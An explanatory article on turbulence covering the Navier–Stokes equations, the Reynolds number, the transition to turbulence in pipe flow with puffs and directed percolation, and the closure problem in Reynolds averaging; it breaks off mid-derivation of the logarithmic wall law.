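# Turbulence: known equations, unexplained behaviour, and the comparison with neural network training

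## What are the Navier–Stokes equations, and what is turbulence?

Turbulence is the irregular motion of a fluid in which eddies of many sizes form, break up and carry one another along. Most rivers are turbulent, as are the wind, the smoke some way above a chimney and the air behind a moving lorry. The opposite is laminar flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid slide smoothly past each other, as when honey runs off a spoon. *The evolution of turbulence theories and the need for continuous wavelets* (2022) traces the word to Leonardo da Vinci, who wrote of "turbolenza" in the sixteenth century.

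The Navier–Stokes equations govern both smooth and turbulent flow. Physicists have had them since the first half of the nineteenth century but have not managed to derive from them the main facts that experimenters measure in turbulent flow. This is largely why turbulence is reputed to be the last great unsolved problem of classical physics.

### The equations, term by term

For a fluid that does not compress, which covers water and also air moving well below the speed of sound, the equations read

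∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, a vector with three components at every point and moment, p is the pressure, ρ is the density (constant here), and f is any outside force per unit mass, such as gravity. The kinematic viscosity ν, viscosity divided by density, measures internal friction, and ∇ denotes rates of change in space. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official statement of a million-dollar prize problem, calls the upper line "just Newton's law f = ma for a fluid element". The terms on the left are accelerations, and those on the right are forces per unit mass.

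The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point, as a meter bolted to a riverbed would measure it. The term (u·∇)u is the transport of momentum by the flow itself. For example, a parcel of water speeds up as it enters a narrower stretch of pipe, even when the velocity at every fixed point stays constant. The pressure term represents the force pushing fluid from high pressure towards low. In the viscous term, ∇² compares the velocity at a point with the average velocity just around it. Friction reduces the difference and turns energy of motion into heat. The lower line states that the fluid is incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. At a solid wall, the fluid moves with the wall. The three components of the momentum equation and the incompressibility condition give four equations for four unknowns, the three velocity components and the pressure,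 so the system is complete.

Only the transport term is nonlinear, because the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. Doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples this term but only doubles the viscous term. The sum of two solutions is generally not a solution, so complicated motions can't be built by adding simple ones, as they can for sound and light. Bistafa (2024) points out in *200 Years of the Navier-Stokes Equation* that many of the exact solutions in textbooks are for flows so simple that the term vanishes, such as steady flow along a straight tube. The same term also creates small motions from large ones. If the velocity varies along a line as sin kx, its product with its own slope is (k/2) sin 2kx, a wave of half the length. Multiplying that wave by its own slope produces a still shorter one. Real eddies in three dimensions are more complicated, but this calculation shows how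 fine detail can arise in a flow that starts with none.

Pressure is peculiar in a different way. No equation tells how it changes with time. It takes whatever value keeps the flow incompressible, and one can find that value by taking the divergence (the ∇· operation) of the upper line. The time derivative and the viscous term drop out, leaving

∇²p = −ρ∇·[(u·∇)u] + ρ∇·f

The equation for the pressure has the same form as the equation for the electric potential around a set of charges. The pressure at one point is a sum of contributions from the velocity at every other point. These contributions weaken with distance but have no delay, so in these equations, stirring one corner of a tank instantly changes the pressure at the far wall. In real water the change travels at the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second, so treating it as instantaneous causes little error in ordinary flows.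 However, this idealisation means that nobody can solve for one piece of the fluid alone.

### Where the equations come from, and what they leave out

The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler wrote the version without friction, now called the Euler equations. He presented it in Berlin on 4 September 1755 and published it in 1757, according to Darrigol and Frisch. At the start of the memoir, Euler hoped that any remaining difficulties would "pertain not to Mechanics but purely to Analysis", in the wording of Frisch's *Translation of Leonhard Euler's: General Principles of the Motion of Fluids* (2008). Analysis here means the mathematics of calculus, and the difficulties are still more or less there.

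Claude-Louis Navier, a French engineer, added friction to the equations of fluid motion in two memoirs read to the Académie des Sciences on 18 March 1822. He assumed that neighbouring molecules exert forces on each other that depend on how fast they move relative to each other. Few people noticed his work. Darrigol (2002), in *Between Hydrodynamics and Elasticity Theory*, counts at least four rediscoveries, by Cauchy in 1823, Poisson in 1829, Saint-Venant in 1837 and George Stokes in 1845. Stokes's paper made no assumption about molecules. Bistafa suggests that the equations kept Stokes's name because he, unlike the others, checked the theory at length against experiments with pendulums, spheres and oscillating disks.

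Many people derived the Navier–Stokes equations from different premises because, as Darrigol notes, they are the only equations of fluid motion compatible with two modest requirements: that the fluid has no preferred direction, and that internal stress grows in proportion to the rate at which the fluid deforms. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a twenty-year effort to rebuild the theory of fluids from symmetries alone also arrives at these equations. Their predictions match experiments in both laminar and turbulent flow. Few physicists would attribute what remains unexplained about turbulence to an error in the equations.

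The equations rest on one approximation, the continuum assumption, which treats a fluid as a continuous substance with a density and a velocity at every point, although it consists of molecules. According to *Remarks on unsolved basic problems of the Navier-Stokes equations*, the density "at a point" is really an average over a small volume ΔV around the point, and random molecular motion makes that average fluctuate by a fraction √(kTκ/ΔV), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and κ the compressibility. For water at room temperature, the formula gives about 4 per cent in a cube one nanometre wide and about one part in a million in a cube one micrometre wide, so the assumption is very good for anything large enough to see.

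It may fail at larger scales than those figures suggest. Eyink (2021), in *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise*, estimates that the random thermal motion of molecules starts to matter at about the Kolmogorov length, the approximate size of the smallest eddies, even though that length is several orders of magnitude greater than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. The smallest eddies carry so little energy that thermal motion can be significant by comparison. Physicists account for this by adding to the equations a random stress whose strength is set by the temperature. This addition changes the description of the smallest motions and also matters for how far ahead anyone can predict a flow.

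### The Reynolds number

Whether a flow is smooth or turbulent depends mostly on the contest between the transport term and the viscous term. L'vov and Procaccia, in *Hydrodynamic Turbulence*, estimate each from a typical speed U and a typical length L. Velocity changes by about U over a distance L, so the transport term is about U²/L and the viscous term about νU/L². Dividing one by the other gives the Reynolds number,

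Re = UL/ν

The Reynolds number, Re, has no units and measures how large inertia is relative to friction. Water has a kinematic viscosity of about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so when it flows at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, Re = 0.1 × 0.02 / 10⁻⁶ = 2,000. Air has a kinematic viscosity about 15 times larger, so its Reynolds number in the same pipe at the same speed is only about 130. The value for water is close to the point at which pipe flow can start to sustain turbulence, as Osborne Reynolds found in 1883 by watching dye in glass tubes.

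If one measures all speeds in units of U and all lengths in units of L, and leaves out the outside force, the upper equation becomes

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

and the Reynolds number is the only constant left in it. Two flows with the same geometry and the same Reynolds number are therefore the same flow at different magnifications, which is why engineers can test a small model in place of a full-sized machine. The form also invites a mistake. At high Re the factor 1/Re is tiny, and it looks safe to drop the viscous term. Doing so gives back the Euler equations, whose smooth solutions lose no energy to friction, while real turbulent flows lose a great deal. Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025), in *Beyond chaos*, add a useful reminder about what a high Reynolds number means in practice. The viscosity of a fluid is fixed and its speed must stay well below that of sound, so the way to very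 large values is size: "think of blue whales and jumbo jets". A whale 25 metres long swimming at 5 metres per second has a Reynolds number of around 10⁸.

### What turbulent flow looks like

No single formula defines turbulence, so people recognise it by a group of observed properties. The first is the presence of eddies of many sizes. The largest eddies in a pipe are about as wide as the pipe. In the 2-centimetre pipe with water at 0.5 metres per second (Re = 10,000), the smallest measure a few hundredths of a millimetre. The range of sizes widens as the Reynolds number rises. In a 2018 lecture to the American Physical Society (APS), McKeon described eddies as regions where the motion is strongly correlated, but acknowledged that researchers still argue over the precise definition.

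Turbulence mixes a fluid and increases the energy needed to move it. A drop of dye spreads across that pipe in seconds when the water is turbulent, compared with something like a day by molecular diffusion in still water. The sideways motion that spreads the dye also carries momentum to the walls, which increases the drag. At Re = 10,000, the standard friction law for laminar flow would give a pressure drop of 40 pascals per metre of pipe. Measurements in smooth pipes, which follow a law that Eyink and Goldenfeld attribute to Blasius, give about 200.

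Turbulent flow is also so sensitive that two flows that start almost identically soon differ in every detail. Simulations cited in *Noise-expansion cascade* (2024) show the energy of the difference growing exponentially. Their statistical averages still agree. If we record the velocity at one point in the pipe today and again tomorrow, the two traces will not match, but their mean and the typical size of their fluctuations will. So will the statistics of the velocity difference between two points a fixed distance apart, which *Gravity and a Geometrization of Turbulence* (2010) gives as the standard thing to study in place of the whole velocity field.

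In a passage that Eyink and Goldenfeld quote, the British physicist G. I. Taylor blamed the slow progress of the subject on attention to "eddies considered as individuals" and proposed to study their average effect, as the theory of gases does with molecules. A gas has a pressure and a temperature, though no single molecule has either, and both follow from the mechanics of the molecules alone. The repeatable averages of turbulence are "emergent" in this modest sense. They belong to the flow as a whole, don't appear in any term of the equations, and as far as anyone knows need no law beyond the equations. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from its molecules in a page or two of algebra, but no corresponding derivation is known for turbulence. "The surprises are in principle explained by the fundamental equations", Fefferman said in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes the Hardest Equations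 in Physics So Difficult?*, but getting from there to a description of how fluids actually move "is very mysterious".

### What would count as an explanation

People disagree about whether turbulence has been explained partly because they want different things from an explanation. An engineer or a weather forecaster may want to predict a particular flow, such as where a gust will be in ten minutes. A mathematician may want a proof that the equations always have well-behaved solutions. A physicist usually wants to derive the statistics, meaning the averages that repeat, from the equations. Achieving one of these goals does not by itself achieve the others.

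In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a limit on how far ahead a particular turbulent flow can be predicted. A tiny initial error first spoils the forecast for the smallest eddies, within about the time one of them takes to turn over. Those eddies disturb the next size up, which turn more slowly, and so on until the forecast is wrong for the largest eddies too. Most of the total time is taken up by the large eddies. Better initial measurements therefore extend the forecast only by the brief turnover times of still smaller eddies, and Lorenz concluded that the span of useful prediction "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". In ordinary chaos, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by the same amount. Simulations of turbulence confirm that error spreads from small eddies to large ones, but the evidence for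 the strict limit at very high Reynolds numbers so far comes from simplified models. Eyink and Goldenfeld conclude that the proper goal is to forecast probabilities. If so, a failure to predict one flow in detail should not count as a failure to explain turbulence.

As Fefferman states the problem, mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts with a smooth velocity and finite energy has a smooth solution for all later time, or whether the solution can break down, with the velocity growing without bound. It can break down, even with no outside force. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of this in November 2026, which Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* Li had argued long before, in *On the True Nature of Turbulence*, that neither a proof nor a disproof of smoothness would solve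 the problem of turbulence, and two-dimensional flow supports this view. Fefferman notes that mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions last forever in two dimensions, but physicists still needed experiments with soap films to test their ideas about friction in two-dimensional turbulence.

When physicists call turbulence unsolved, most of them mean its statistics, though they do not agree on what a solution would look like. Pandit and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Properties of Turbulence*, regard turbulence as a collection of problems. Sreenivasan takes much the same view, and ended a 1999 review of the field by asking how one would recognise a solution. McComb (2024), in *What is isotropic turbulence and why is it important?*, replies that researchers must first agree on the problem, and perhaps accept that any solution will be approximate, to some acceptable accuracy.

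Nelkin (1999), in *Resource Letter TF-1*, compares two older problems that physicists now regard as closed. One was the behaviour of fluids at the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Physicists solved it with a new theoretical idea, the renormalization group, which explained why very different substances behave alike there. The other was the theory of ordinary liquids. Computer simulations gradually reproduced the important measurements without a comparable new idea, and people stopped calling the problem unsolved. Nelkin thought turbulence might also be resolved gradually through simulation, even though its scaling laws look more like those of the critical point.

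## Why does smooth flow in a pipe become turbulent?

Nelkin's comparison with the critical point has worked best for the onset of turbulence in a pipe. Many specialists now treat this onset as a phase transition, a collective change of state like the loss of magnetism in heated iron, and put it at a Reynolds number of about 2,040, a figure they settled on only in 2011. For much of the previous century, theorists had looked for the speed at which the smooth flow becomes unstable, but smooth flow in a pipe seems to remain stable to very small disturbances at any speed.

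### Reynolds's experiment

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances* (1883), Reynolds described drawing water through three glass tubes about 1.4 metres long, with bores of roughly 27, 15 and 8 millimetres. Each tube lay inside a large tank and had a flared mouth so water could enter without eddying. A separate tube released a streak of dye at the mouth, and a valve at the far end controlled the water's speed.

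At low speed the dye ran down the tube in a straight line. As Reynolds gradually opened the valve, the line held until it suddenly mixed with the water and coloured the rest of the tube. By the light of an electric spark, he saw that the cloud consisted of separate curls. The speed at which this happened was proportional to the viscosity and inversely proportional to the width of the tube, so the flow always broke down at roughly the same value of what we now call the Reynolds number. Stokes singled out this relation as new in his referee's report of April 1883. The engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia gives Reynolds's values in modern terms as 11,800 to 14,300.

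Reynolds got figures that high only by taking great care. He let the tank stand for hours before a run. When he heated the water to change its viscosity, the tank lost heat through its sides and slow currents upset the results, so he cooled the water with ice instead. Then he put an open coil of wire in the tube to disturb the flow, and eddies appeared at less than half the previous critical speed. He suspected that the flow was stable to small disturbances but unstable to large ones.

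If so, there should be a second, lower critical speed, below which even violent eddies die out. Dye could not reveal it, because disturbed water mixes the dye immediately. Reynolds therefore fed water from the Manchester main into lead pipes 16 feet long, through a connection designed to stir it up. He gave the water about ten feet to settle and measured the pressure drop over the last five. Up to a certain speed, the drop grew in proportion to the speed, as it does in laminar flow. Somewhat above that speed, it grew as the 1.72 power of the speed. For a given pipe and temperature, the change came at about a sixth of the speed at which the dye had broken up. Reynolds's 1895 paper, which introduced his method of averaging the equations, put the lower critical Reynolds number between 1,900 and 2,000.

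In the narrower tubes he also saw "flashes" that he could not explain. These were disturbed patches, two or three inches long, that travelled down the tube with smooth water ahead and behind. They were often the first disturbance to appear, and they became more frequent as the speed rose, until the whole flow was disturbed.

### Why small disturbances are the wrong place to look

The standard way to test a smooth flow is to add a small disturbance and calculate whether it grows. If U is the laminar flow and u the disturbance, the Navier–Stokes equations give

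∂u/∂t = −(U·∇)u − (u·∇)U − (u·∇)u − ∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

The term (u·∇)u is quadratic in the disturbance u. If u is a hundredth of the laminar flow U, this term is about a hundredth the size of the neighbouring terms, so theorists drop it. The remaining equation is linear, and its solutions are sums of modes, patterns that keep their shape while they grow or shrink exponentially. One growing mode is enough to destroy the laminar flow, because no real flow is completely undisturbed. If every mode shrinks, the flow is linearly stable.

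William Orr in 1907 and Arnold Sommerfeld in 1908 reduced this calculation, for flow between parallel walls, to a single equation. Take a wave φ(y)e^{ik(x−ct)}, where x runs along the flow, y runs across it, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and the slopes of the wave give the two components of the disturbance velocity. Then

(U − c)(φ″ − k²φ) − U″φ = (1/(ikRe))(φ″″ − 2k²φ″ + k⁴φ)

with primes for rates of change across the flow. Because the fluid must be at rest at the walls, only certain values of c are possible, and the wave grows if c has a positive imaginary part. For pressure-driven flow in a flat channel, a growing wave first appears at a Reynolds number of 5,772 (using half the gap and the speed at the centre), yet experimenters see turbulence there at around 1,000.

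In a round pipe the disagreement is worse, because the corresponding calculation gives no growing mode. Avila, Barkley and Hof (2023), in *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, report that computations have reached a Reynolds number of ten million without finding one. Chen, Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Linear stability of pipe Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime*, proved stability when the Reynolds number is large. Reynolds believed in 1883 that he had derived an instability from friction at the wall, but later work did not confirm this for pipes. Experiments are consistent with the mathematics, and in 1961 Pfenninger kept the flow in a pipe laminar up to a Reynolds number of 100,000. At high Reynolds numbers even the Earth's rotation can visibly distort the flow.

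So how does a stable flow become turbulent? Part of the answer is that a disturbance can grow a great deal before it decays, even when every mode shrinks. A pair of weak vortices lying along the pipe lifts slow water away from the wall and pushes fast water towards it, which leaves long streaks of slow and fast flow. A toy version has a vortex strength a and a streak strength b:

da/dt = −a/Re

db/dt = a − b/Re

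On their own, the vortices and the streaks each decay at the rate 1/Re. But if the vortices start at strength ε and the streaks at zero, the streak strength is b = εte^(−t/Re), which climbs to about 0.37εRe before it fades. At a Reynolds number of 2,000, a vortex strength of 0.001 produces a streak strength of 0.74. At that strength, the quadratic term is far from negligible, and the streaks become unstable and break up into turbulence.

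The energy for all this comes from the laminar flow; the quadratic term only moves energy around within the disturbance. The disturbance needed to trigger turbulence gets smaller as the Reynolds number rises, roughly as 1/Re in experiments that create such vortices with jets. It is not known to reach zero at any Reynolds number. The upper critical value Reynolds measured therefore depended mostly on how still he could keep the water in his tank.

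### Flows that do become unstable in steps

Some flows behave as linear theory predicts, and Reynolds studied one of them. He filled a tube half with carbon disulphide and half with water, then corked and tilted it so that the two liquids slid past each other in opposite directions. Regular waves appeared at a definite speed, many times lower than the critical speed for one-way flow in a tube of the same size. The waves grew gradually, and the speed at which they appeared hardly depended on how still the liquids had been beforehand.

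In a layer of fluid heated from below, or in fluid between two cylinders when the inner one turns, the smooth state gives way to another orderly flow, which in turn becomes unstable. Lev Landau in 1944 and Eberhard Hopf in 1948 proposed that turbulence is the end of a very long series of such steps, each adding an oscillation with a new frequency. David Ruelle and Floris Takens argued in 1971 that a few steps should be enough, because motion with several independent frequencies can easily become chaotic.

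Landau's sum of many oscillations would have a spectrum made of many sharp peaks, while the chaos proposed by Ruelle and Takens would have a broad, continuous one. In 1975 Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney used laser light to measure the velocity of fluid between two cylinders as they turned the inner one faster. They saw three transitions, each adding a frequency, and then all the sharp peaks disappeared at a well-defined higher speed. This contradicted Landau's proposal and was at least compatible with Ruelle and Takens's.

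Neither route describes a pipe, since both start from an instability that pipe flow doesn't have. They also don't describe the flow between the cylinders when only the outer one turns. Eyink and Goldenfeld note that turbulence then sets in far below the Reynolds number of the linear instability, so that instability is irrelevant in practice. In flows of this kind, turbulence appears at full strength in one place while the fluid elsewhere is still laminar. A theory of how the motion grows more complicated over time doesn't explain whether the turbulent region spreads.

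### Turbulence that does not last

Every possible velocity field in the pipe can be pictured as one point in a very large abstract space. Laminar flow is a single point, and nearby points move towards it. Below a Reynolds number of about 81, every disturbance shrinks steadily. At higher Reynolds numbers, the equations have other exact solutions. The first ones researchers found, in 2003 and 2004, were travelling waves, which are arrangements of vortices and streaks that move down the pipe without changing shape. Later computations traced them down to a Reynolds number of 773. They appear in pairs and do not branch off from the laminar flow, so studying small disturbances to it could not have revealed them.

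The waves that matter for turbulence are unstable, so a real flow passes near one and then moves towards another. Experimenters have seen flow patterns that briefly resemble the computed waves. The early solutions filled the whole length of a short computational pipe, whereas real turbulence near its onset comes in patches. *Streamwise-localized solutions at the onset of turbulence in pipe flow* (2012) provided solutions confined to a patch, which appear near a Reynolds number of 1,430 in simulations that force the flow to be symmetric. Further instabilities then make the motion chaotic, and at about 1,545 the set of chaotic states touches the boundary that separates it from states returning to laminar flow. Above that value, a flow can stay chaotic for a long time and then abruptly become laminar. Nobody has yet traced the same sequence without the imposed symmetry.

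If the chaos erases any trace of how it started, the chance of escape should be the same in every second, and the fraction of patches still turbulent should fall exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. Experiments and simulations agree with this. The patches are Reynolds's flashes, which researchers now call puffs. A puff is about ten pipe diameters long and moves at roughly the average speed of the water. Faster laminar water runs into it from upstream and supplies its energy. The turbulence flattens the velocity profile, and the flattened flow just downstream can't sustain more turbulence, so the puff stays short. A second puff less than about 20 diameters downstream of the first decays for the same reason.

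Some early measurements suggested that the average lifetime of a puff becomes infinite at a particular Reynolds number, which would have been a natural critical point. Measurements in longer pipes, with better statistics, showed that the lifetime grows very fast but stays finite. Every puff eventually decays, so whether turbulence persists depends on whether puffs produce new ones first.

### Decay against splitting

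Before 2011, researchers did not agree on the lower critical value. Textbooks mostly gave figures from 1,700 to 2,300. According to Nautilus' *How Does Turbulence Get Started?*, the physicist Bruno Eckhardt noticed in 2009 that the English Wikipedia gave 2,300, the German one 2,320 and the Spanish one a range of 2,000 to 4,000.

Kerstin Avila and colleagues settled the question in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2011), 128 years after Reynolds's paper. They used a glass tube 15 metres (3,750 diameters) long and 4 millimetres wide, smooth enough to keep undisturbed flow laminar up to a Reynolds number of 4,400. They created one puff of turbulence by injecting a jet of water through a tiny hole in the wall for about a hundredth of a second. A pressure sensor near the inlet confirmed there was only one puff, and another further downstream recorded whether none, one or two arrived. They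 held the Reynolds number to within 5 for up to 45 hours at a time.

Near the critical point, a puff lasts far longer than it takes to travel through any such tube, so the team counted how many puffs split on the way. This fraction gives the average time to split because a puff's chance of splitting, like its chance of decaying, doesn't depend on its age. If the average is a million units (one unit being the time in which the water moves one diameter) and each puff is in view for 3,300, about one puff in 300 will split. The team observed 2,000 puffs for a typical data point and up to 60,000 for the hardest. Two independent simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations gave matching splitting times at the higher Reynolds numbers, where puffs split quickly enough to simulate.

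With earlier measurements of decay, the results fit two formulas:

average time to decay = exp[exp(0.005556 Re − 8.499)]

average time to split = exp[exp(−0.003115 Re + 9.161)]

An exponential of an exponential is extraordinarily steep, as a few values show. The longest times here are extrapolations.

| Reynolds number | Average time to decay | Average time to split |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 840,000 | 140 million |
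| 2,040 | 25 million | 15 million |
| 2,100 | 21 billion | 920,000 |

The curves cross at a Reynolds number of 2,040, give or take 10. Below that, puffs usually decay before they split and turbulence dies out, while above it they multiply. At the crossing, a puff travels about 20 million pipe diameters before it decays or splits, which would be 80 kilometres in this tube. Checking whether turbulence survived to the end of a laboratory pipe was therefore bound to give a wrong critical value, which would depend on the pipe's length.

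One plausible explanation for the double exponential is that a puff decays only when the strongest turbulence anywhere inside it falls below some threshold. The probability that the largest of many fluctuating quantities is below a value x is often exp(−e^(−x)), in suitable units. If the threshold shifts steadily with the Reynolds number, the average wait for decay is an exponential of an exponential. *Do extreme events trigger turbulence decay?* (2020) tested this idea with more than 1,000 simulated pipe flows. Avila, Barkley and Hof still consider the physical event that ends a puff unidentified.

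### Directed percolation

Puffs can decay or produce new puffs, but they never appear spontaneously in laminar flow. In 1986 Yves Pomeau pointed out that a front between turbulent and laminar fluid has much in common with directed percolation, a simple model in statistical physics. The model starts with a row of sites, some of them active. At each time step, an active site can activate each of its neighbours in the next row with probability p, and an inactive region can't become active by itself. The process is "directed" because activity passes only forward in time. All activity eventually stops if p is below a critical value, but it can continue forever if p is above it. Simple epidemics and forest fires belong to the same class (*The phase transition to turbulence in spatially extended shear flows*, 2021).

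The useful feature of such a class is that its members share certain numbers, the critical exponents, whatever they are made of. For directed percolation along a line, the active fraction just above the critical point should grow as

turbulent fraction ∝ (Re − Re_c)^0.276

where Re_c is the critical Reynolds number. The fraction rises continuously from zero, but so steeply that a flow ten times closer to the critical point still has about half as much turbulence. The gaps between active regions should also have no typical size at the critical point. Experiments with fluid between cylinders, in a setup narrow enough to be nearly one-dimensional, match both predictions.

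Pipes are much harder to study because the flow evolves so slowly. In *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (2017), Mukund and Hof created a new puff at the inlet whenever one left the far end, which made the pipe effectively endless. At a Reynolds number of 2,020 all the puffs eventually disappeared, and at 2,060 some turbulence persisted. These results, from a flow with many interacting puffs, confirmed the 2011 estimate, but the experiment could not get close enough to the critical point to test the exponents.

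In *Directed percolation and puff jamming near the transition to pipe turbulence* (2024), Lemoult, Mukund and colleagues sent trains of puffs down a pipe and measured how each affected its neighbours. A puff pushes its downstream neighbour away and can shorten that neighbour's life more than a hundredfold. A puff is also less likely to split when another is close downstream. They then put these measured interactions into a computer model that treats each puff as a point in a pipe 100 million diameters long. The model has a continuous transition at a Reynolds number of 2,040.22, with the exponents of directed percolation.

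They call this a definitive resolution of the pipe problem. The evidence is strong, but nobody has observed the exponents in a real pipe. The scaling holds only within about 0.05 per cent of the critical point, or one unit of Reynolds number. Further away, the puffs crowd together at regular distances, like cars in a traffic jam. Experiments confirm the model's predictions of these jams to within two units of the critical point. Lemoult and colleagues estimate that a single measurement well inside the scaling range would require a pipe 4,000 metres long and take about 100 years.

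It's also unclear how general the result is. *Phase Transition to Turbulence via Moving Fronts* (2024) describes a simulation of flow between sliding plates in which the usual turbulent bands could not form. Turbulence instead spread by advancing fronts, in a different and simpler kind of transition. Directed percolation seems to apply only when turbulence comes in separate patches.

The theory also starts from puffs, taking their measured rates of decay and splitting as inputs. Simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations reproduce these rates, but nobody has derived them, or the number 2,040, mathematically from the equations. The most recent progress is on splitting. In *An Optimal Seed Reveals the Dynamical Route to Spontaneous Splitting*, Liu, Ni and Guan (2026) used a simplified model of a puff to find the weakest disturbance that makes it split, and compared the result with 11 splittings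 in full simulations. In both, the puff stretches, a laminar gap opens inside it, and the downstream piece becomes a new puff. Liu and colleagues offer this only as a possible basis for explaining the splitting times.

Above a Reynolds number of about 2,300, turbulent patches no longer remain separate puffs. They expand into the laminar water around them and soon fill the pipe, except for laminar gaps that keep opening and closing. Kapon, Grafke and Frishman (2026), in *Laminar gaps mirror turbulent puffs in pipe flow*, simulated these gaps at Reynolds numbers from 2,400 to 2,550 and found that most behave like laminar counterparts of puffs. They hold a preferred width and close at random, after an average of about 90 time units at 2,400 and 40 at 2,550. Kapon and colleagues suggest that the gaps cease to exist near 2,900. The gaps may instead only become rarer, in which case there is no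 sharp point at which a pipe becomes turbulent throughout.

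## Why can the equations not simply be averaged?

For turbulent flow in a pipe, an engineer usually needs only the average velocity and the pressure drop, not the motion of each eddy. But averaging the Navier–Stokes equations leaves more unknowns than equations, so they can't be solved directly for the averages. Reynolds showed this in 1895 in *On the Dynamical Theory of Incompressible Viscous Fluids*, and engineers and physicists have been adding assumptions to make up the difference ever since.

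### The term that averaging leaves behind

Reynolds wrote the velocity as a mean plus a fluctuation, u = U + u′. He took the mean over a small region of fluid, while most people now take it over many repetitions of the same flow. Angle brackets denote the average, so ⟨u⟩ = U and ⟨u′⟩ = 0. Terms that contain the velocity only once are easy to average, because U simply replaces u. The transport term contains products of two velocities, and for these

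⟨u_i u_j⟩ = U_i U_j + ⟨u′_i u′_j⟩

where i and j each stand for one of the three directions. The last term survives because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a velocity is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its mean is 2 and the square of the mean is 4, but the mean of the squares is 5. Without an outside force, the averaged momentum equation is

∂U_i/∂t + (U·∇)U_i = −(1/ρ)∂⟨p⟩/∂x_i + ν∇²U_i − ∂⟨u′_i u′_j⟩/∂x_j

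with the last term summed over j. It looks like the original equation apart from that term.

The Reynolds stresses, −ρ⟨u′_i u′_j⟩, represent momentum carried by the fluctuations. Fluid moving away from a pipe wall is usually slower than the fluid it joins, and fluid moving towards the wall is usually faster. This exchange slows the fluid in the middle of the pipe and speeds up the fluid near the wall, much as viscous friction does, but its effect is far larger except in a thin layer at the wall.

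Swapping i and j doesn't change the stress, so there are six different stresses. The four equations therefore have ten unknowns (three mean velocities, the mean pressure and the six stresses).

One can write an equation for the stresses too. Subtracting the averaged equation from the full one gives an equation for u′. Multiplying it by another component of u′ and averaging gives the rate of change of ⟨u′_i u′_j⟩. But the transport term now contributes averages of three fluctuations, of which ten are different, along with averages that involve the pressure. The equations for the triple averages contain fifteen quadruple averages, and so on. A single number u that obeys du/dt = −νu − u² shows the same pattern:

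d⟨u⟩/dt = −ν⟨u⟩ − ⟨u²⟩

d⟨u²⟩/dt = −2ν⟨u²⟩ − 2⟨u³⟩

d⟨u³⟩/dt = −3ν⟨u³⟩ − 3⟨u⁴⟩

Every line is exact, but there is always one more unknown than there are lines. This is the closure problem, and it usually appears when someone averages a nonlinear rule, including the rule for training a neural network. Without the u² term, the first line would be enough. Many different flows share the same mean velocity but then develop differently, so the mean alone can't determine how it will change.

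Reynolds wanted to know how turbulence gets its energy, and was not trying to close the equations. He found that the rate at which eddies draw energy from the mean flow is given by one term, −ρ⟨u′_i u′_j⟩∂U_i/∂x_j, which appears with opposite signs in the energy budgets of the mean flow and of the fluctuations. He assumed a form of eddy between parallel plates, compared its energy gain with its loss to friction, and estimated that turbulence could not survive below a Reynolds number of 517. Launder (2015), in *First steps in modelling turbulence and its origins*, recounts that both referees struggled with the paper. One of them, Stokes, called it "very obscure" but was willing to see it printed.

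### Eddies treated as molecules

The most popular way to cut the chain is older than the chain. Joseph Boussinesq, a French mathematician and physicist, presented it to the Académie des Sciences in 1872. According to Schmitt (2007), in *About Boussinesq's turbulent viscosity hypothesis*, Boussinesq averaged the equations more than twenty years before Reynolds but treated the average of a product as the product of the averages, and so missed the new stresses. He then brought in something equivalent by analogy with gases. Molecules wandering between layers of a gas carry momentum and so produce viscosity. If eddies do the same on a larger scale, the averaged flow should obey the Navier–Stokes equations with a much larger viscosity. In modern notation,

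⟨u′_i u′_j⟩ = (2/3)k δ_ij − ν_T(∂U_i/∂x_j + ∂U_j/∂x_i)

Here k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, which is half their mean square, and δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The eddy viscosity ν_T is a property of the flow and varies from place to place. The pressure can absorb the k term, so one unknown, ν_T, replaces six.

The formula assumes that the stresses line up with the local stretching and shearing of the mean flow. In a flow whose mean velocity has one component and varies only with distance from a wall, the formula makes the fluctuations equally strong in all three directions, but in real flows of this kind the fluctuations along the stream are much the strongest. Schmitt tested the alignment in simulations and experiments, using a number that is 1 when the alignment is perfect and about 0.86 when the two are 30 degrees apart. He concluded that the hypothesis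 is "almost never verified". The analogy with gases is weak because the mean flow hardly changes over the tiny distance a molecule travels between collisions, whereas the largest eddies are as big as the flow itself.

Someone still has to supply ν_T. In 1925 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl proposed

ν_T = ℓ²|dU/dy|

where y is the distance across the flow and the mixing length ℓ is roughly how far a lump of fluid moves before it blends with its surroundings. One chooses ℓ to suit the flow. In a jet it is a fixed fraction of the width, found by experiment. Near a wall Prandtl took it to be proportional to the distance from the wall, ℓ = κy, on the idea that a wall limits the size of nearby eddies. The number κ, about 0.4, is the Kármán constant, after Theodore von Kármán. It also comes from measurement.

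### The logarithmic law and its constant

With this choice of ℓ, the mean velocity near a wall follows in a few lines. Let the friction of the fluid on the wall be ρu_τ² per unit area, which defines a velocity u_τ. Close to the wall, though not so close that viscosity matters, the Reynolds stress carries nearly all of this friction. Then

(κy)²(dU/dy)² = u_τ²

so dU/dy = u_τ/(κy), and integrating gives

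U/u_τ = (1/κ) ln(yu_τ/ν) + B

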